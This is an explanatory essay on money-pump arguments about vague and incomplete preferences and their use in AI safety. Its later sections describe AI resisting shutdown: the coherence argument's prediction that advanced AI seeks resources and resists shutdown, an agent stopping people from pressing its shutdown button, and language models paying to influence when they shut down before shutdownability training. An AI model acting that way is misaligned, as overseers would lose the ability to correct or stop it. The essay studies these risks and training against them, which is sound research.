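If Brown's preferences are vague, we can check what she would do in the greengrocer's original case under each precise ranking that might be hers. If she values an orange at over a dollar more than an apple, she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and ends up with two oranges. If she values an orange more, but by less than a dollar, she refuses both offers. If she prefers apples, she refuses the first offer, accepts the second and ends up with two apples. At the boundaries between these cases, she is indifferent about one trade but prefers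 to refuse the other. She does not accept both offers under any of these rankings.

If Brown's preferences are vague and she accepts both trades, she has made a mistake on every ranking, although it may be indeterminate which trade was the mistake. To find both trades attractive, she has to judge the first by a ranking that favours oranges and the second by one that favours apples. If her preferences instead have a gap, neither trade goes against them.

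Vagueness makes the loss easier to criticise, but it does not give Brown a way to avoid it. Once she has paid a dollar for the orange, swapping it back is better on a ranking that favours apples, because the dollar is gone either way. She could protect herself by settling on one ranking and sticking to it, which takes the same kind of steadiness as keeping to a plan.

Rabinowicz gave a similar example in 2012, which Gustafsson discusses in a note. An agent is undecided between two rankings, which from best to worst are B, A, A− and A, A−, B. The first ranking favors swapping A for B, and the second favors swapping B for A−, but both put A− below A. Rabinowicz uses this to argue that a series of choices can be irrational even if no choice in it is, which would undermine the argument for precaution.

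Gustafsson replies that the agent in this example must be ignoring where her first swap might lead. Rabinowicz suggested changing the example so that she is confident, wrongly, that she would keep B. Gustafsson still objects that if the series is irrational but no single choice in it is, its irrationality could not guide her away from completing it at any point. That is a good reason not to call the series irrational, but it doesn't rule out that she was just unlucky.

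Rabinowicz's two rankings represent a gap in the agent's preferences, since she prefers one thing to another only when both rankings agree. The same two rankings could instead represent a vague preference, if one of them is hers but it is indeterminate which.

Whether the money-pump argument that preferences must be transitive works depends on this difference. In the 2016 paper, Gustafsson argues that it fails if rational preferences can have gaps, but works if they can be indeterminate and must be complete. Suppose you like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, but you do not like A at least as much as C. If your preferences are complete, you must prefer C to A, so you have a reason to trade A for C. If they can have gaps, you may have no preference between A and C, and so no such reason. Vagueness does not remove the reason, because each of the rankings that might be yours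 is complete. Neither gaps nor vagueness helps Jones, because she definitely has all three preferences in her cycle.

John Broome thinks that supposed examples of parity are really examples of vagueness. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) argues, separately from his money pump, that parity and vagueness are distinct. The paper is about what explains borderline cases in ethics, such as how many strangers you may leave unsaved to save a friend. He points out that there may be no precise moment at which it becomes wrong to destroy an embryo, although it is hard to see which two values would be incommensurable there.

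He also argues that parity usually involves vagueness. Suppose Michelangelo and Mozart are on a par in creativity, and imagine a series of less and less creative Michelangelos. Eventually one of them is clearly less creative than Mozart, but there seems to be no sharp point at which this becomes true. Brown's gap is probably vague too. One dollar does not close it and a thousand presumably would, but there may be no exact price at which she starts to prefer one fruit to the other.

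## What the argument adds to predictions about advanced AI

People who work on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how advanced systems will behave. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT), sets out their reasoning, known as the coherence argument, in two premises. First, an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off than another available strategy in some respect it cares about, and better off in none. Second, sufficiently advanced AI will not choose dominated strategies. If both premises are true, advanced AI will act as an expected utility maximiser, and many people expect such systems to seek resources and resist shutdown.

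Dougherty's paper does not mention AI, and Thornley works with pumps from Chang and Gustafsson instead. Unlike their conclusions, the conclusion of the coherence argument is a prediction about what machines will do. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, so a policy he considers irrational could still make the prediction false if machines followed it.

### Support for the first premise

Thornley denies that any theorem establishes the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent acts as an expected utility maximiser exactly when its preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It doesn't show that agents who violate the axioms lose anything. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

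One commenter objected that an extremely powerful AI could violate the axioms in some tiny case that never comes up, and that this violation would hardly matter. Thornley answered that he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent who violates the axioms would choose a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

So the first premise has to be supported by a separate money-pump argument for each axiom. The deluxe pump gives a reason against cyclic preferences, provided that the preferences are separable and the choices causally independent. Jones's three preferences are enough for this argument, even if her other preferences are incomplete. By contrast, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

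But an agent can avoid cycles without having a complete ranking, as Brown does. Thornley traces the coherence argument to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which he thinks wrongly treats any preferences without cycles as a complete order. Continuity raises a separate problem because, as Adam Bales observed in 2023, nobody has a money pump against agents who violate it. The closest case is an agent who will pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of some outcome. That may be strange, but the agent isn't certain to lose.

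### Jones as a machine

The deluxe pump applies better to some artificial agents than to people. Suppose three copies of a program with Jones's preferences each handle one of Mr Whippee's offers, and none of them knows what the others did. Their choices are independent, since no copy's answer affects another's, and each copy accepts, even if it doesn't know that there are other offers. A philosopher might excuse the resulting loss because the copies were ignorant, but someone predicting their behaviour only needs to know that the loss would happen.

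A system that remembers its earlier answers could instead follow a single policy for all three offers, which its developers might set in advance. If they train it to refuse every trade, it loses nothing. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to refuse the vanilla at the third offer, but that doesn't give us a reason to expect the system to accept it. However, if we infer a system's preferences from its choices, a system that keeps its chocolate at the third offer does not show the preference that completes the cycle.

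Training might also remove the cycle. Dougherty assumes that Jones's choices do not change her later preferences, but this is false of a system whose developers keep retraining it on the results of its trades. If losses from cyclic preferences were common in training and were penalized, we should expect the cycles to disappear. This supports the second premise, but only for the kinds of trades that training includes.

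### Choice rules for agents with gaps

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom. He models it as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any trade that makes them worse off. He argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. So the deluxe pump, which is an argument only against cyclic preferences, gives no reason to expect a single maximiser rather than a committee.

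Here is an example with a two-member committee (the numbers are not Wentworth's). A+ is a slightly better version of A, which Thornley calls a sweetening of A.

| Option | First member's utility | Second member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A− | 4 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 1 |
| A+ | 6 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 5 |

Thornley objects that Wentworth's rule can make an agent miss gains as well as avoid losses. Suppose the agent has A and is offered B for A and then, if it accepts, A− for B. The first member vetoes B, so the agent keeps A and avoids the loss. But if the second offer is A+ instead, the first member still vetoes B, and the agent ends up with A, although two trades would have got it A+, which both members prefer.

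He proposes that an agent should never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent with this rule may trade A for B. If someone then offers it A−, it refuses, because it has already turned down A, which it likes more than A−. It has no preference between B and A−, so refusing does not go against its preferences.

Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If it prefers A to B, the rule excludes B. This would go against the agent's preferences if it also preferred B to C. But by transitivity it would then prefer A to both, so it would have foreseen this choice and kept A.

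Thornley's rule also protects Brown from Gustafsson's precaution pump. After turning down a free orange, she would not pay a dollar for one, so she could safely go on to the last step and keep her apple. Gustafsson would call the free orange a sunk cost. Thornley replies that the coherence argument works only if advanced AI ignores what it has turned down, and an AI that follows his rule does not ignore it.

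As stated, the rule takes only past choices into account, so it would not stop the agent from keeping A and missing A+. In a later comment, Thornley proposed a fuller version called the Caprice Rule. Under it, the agent rules out any series of trades if another available series leads to a result that is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one, then chooses freely among the rest. With A+ on offer, the agent would take B first and then either keep it or trade it for A+.

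*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns this idea into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and picks one that none of the others beat earlier. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proof assumes only that no cycle of "at least as preferred" contains a strict preference, which is weaker than full transitivity. The deluxe pump supports part of that assumption, so in this debate it helps defenders of incomplete preferences as much as their opponents.

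### Would the gaps last?

An agent that follows these rules may come to look as if it has no gaps. If it has traded A for B, it will always refuse A−, and an observer who saw only that choice might conclude that it prefers B. Petersen replies that both A and B were acceptable at the start. He likens the agent to a mule that cannot compare hay with water. We can predict where the mule will go once it starts walking, but it still chose arbitrarily.

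He also considers agents that discover new options along the way. Under some assumptions, including that there are no chance events, he proves that the number of options the agent can still choose arbitrarily is at least the number of groups of mutually comparable options. The table has two such groups, one with the versions of A and one with B, so the agent never has to settle between A+ and B.

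Wentworth objected that the agent in effect completes its preferences at the start, when it picks a plan. If it has a gap in its preferences between its shutdown button being pressed and not being pressed, it might plan for either outcome and then stop people from interfering. Petersen's distinction between what an agent may choose and what it does choose is sound, but what it does choose matters more to someone trying to switch it off.

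Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, go further, arguing that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. Their example is a committee of two people sharing a pizza. David gives mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy utilities of 1, 2 and 3, while John gives them 2, 3 and 1. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

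Suppose David and John have a half chance of facing each swap. With the vetoes, they get mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. If they agree in advance to drop both vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. This raises David's average utility from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2. When one swap is more likely than the other, they can both still gain by dropping each veto with a different probability.

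Thornley replied that the problem lies in short-sighted vetoes, not in gaps, because an agent that compares whole plans would make the swaps without any agreement. That seems right, but in these trades such an agent would act as if it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which is the ranking Wentworth and Lorell say it would adopt.

Wentworth also objected that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that an agent can assign probabilities to future offers, and that missing a gain gives it no reason to change if it never learns of the miss. But he grants elsewhere that it may be unreasonable to assume that advanced AI will know the offers in advance. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It picks C over A, then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It has lost two cents to get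 A, which it would have taken at once if it had foreseen the offers. A developer who saw this happen often would have a reason to retrain it.

Bales doubts that avoiding every such loss is worthwhile. A money pump does no harm unless someone knows the agent's preferences, has the right goods to trade and wants to exploit it. Such a person could also cheat a perfect expected utility maximiser by lying to it. Making an AI's preferences fit the axioms takes effort that could instead improve it in other ways, and exact maximisation may require too much computation. He notes that companies survive in competitive markets even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. He expects pressure towards approximate maximisation, especially where exploitation is likely. This prediction is much weaker than the second premise, and more plausible.

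### Measuring the preferences of language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility distribution to each outcome. They found that larger models had fewer cycles and more confident preferences, and they treat this confidence as a form of completeness. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also found consistent answers. It fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, such as countries and policy, and these correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% in every case. But when the experimenters looked for the same preferences in the models' behaviour, the preferences failed to act as incentives.

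*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models against two statistical versions of transitivity, and only Llama 3 8B Instruct violated both. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context. If a model preferred A to B in one context, B to C in another and C to A in a third, its ranking within each context could be transitive, but a trader who controlled the context could still money-pump it.

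These results fit the idea that more capable models have fewer cycles, but they do not show that the models avoid cycles because cycles lead to losses, which is the reasoning behind the second premise.

The evidence on completeness is weaker, because a model can give a confident answer even where the preferences have a gap. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences that left two bundles incomparable. In a check on two models, they almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", though they got every matched question with a definite answer right. The experimenters supplied these preferences and did not test the models' own, but the result is a reason not to infer completeness from forced choices.

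A better test would slightly improve one of two outcomes that a model picks about equally often, then check whether the model switches to the improved one, as an indifferent model would. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) has suitable materials, with 146 outcomes that each come in seven versions from worse to better. GPT-5.5 compared versions of the same outcome in 6,132 questions, but finding a gap would require comparing them with a different outcome.

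### Training gaps on purpose

Thornley wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. He proposes training an agent to have no preference between courses of action that last different lengths of time, while still preferring better results to worse ones among those of the same length. The agent would then have no reason to give anything up to delay or hasten its shutdown.

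*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* describes a reward for this purpose. The agent plays a series of short episodes that it cannot tell apart, and it gets less reward for repeatedly choosing the same episode length. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as it can within that length. Simple agents in grid worlds learned to do both.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to new agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The grid-world agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues then gave the language models an unfamiliar task in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's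 from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was Qwen's most likely choice on 59% of prompts and Llama's on 53%, and after training those shares fell to 1% and zero.

A probability of 0.30 is still high for an agent that is supposed to have no preference about when it shuts down. Choosing randomly between lengths is also consistent with either indifference or a gap in the agent's preferences, unless the agent keeps choosing randomly when one length becomes slightly more rewarding. Still, these agents became less likely to interfere with their shutdown without becoming less useful, which counts against the idea that training for competence must also produce complete preferences. The language models are small by 2026 standards, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument is about what a more capable agent would do if it could change its own preferences.
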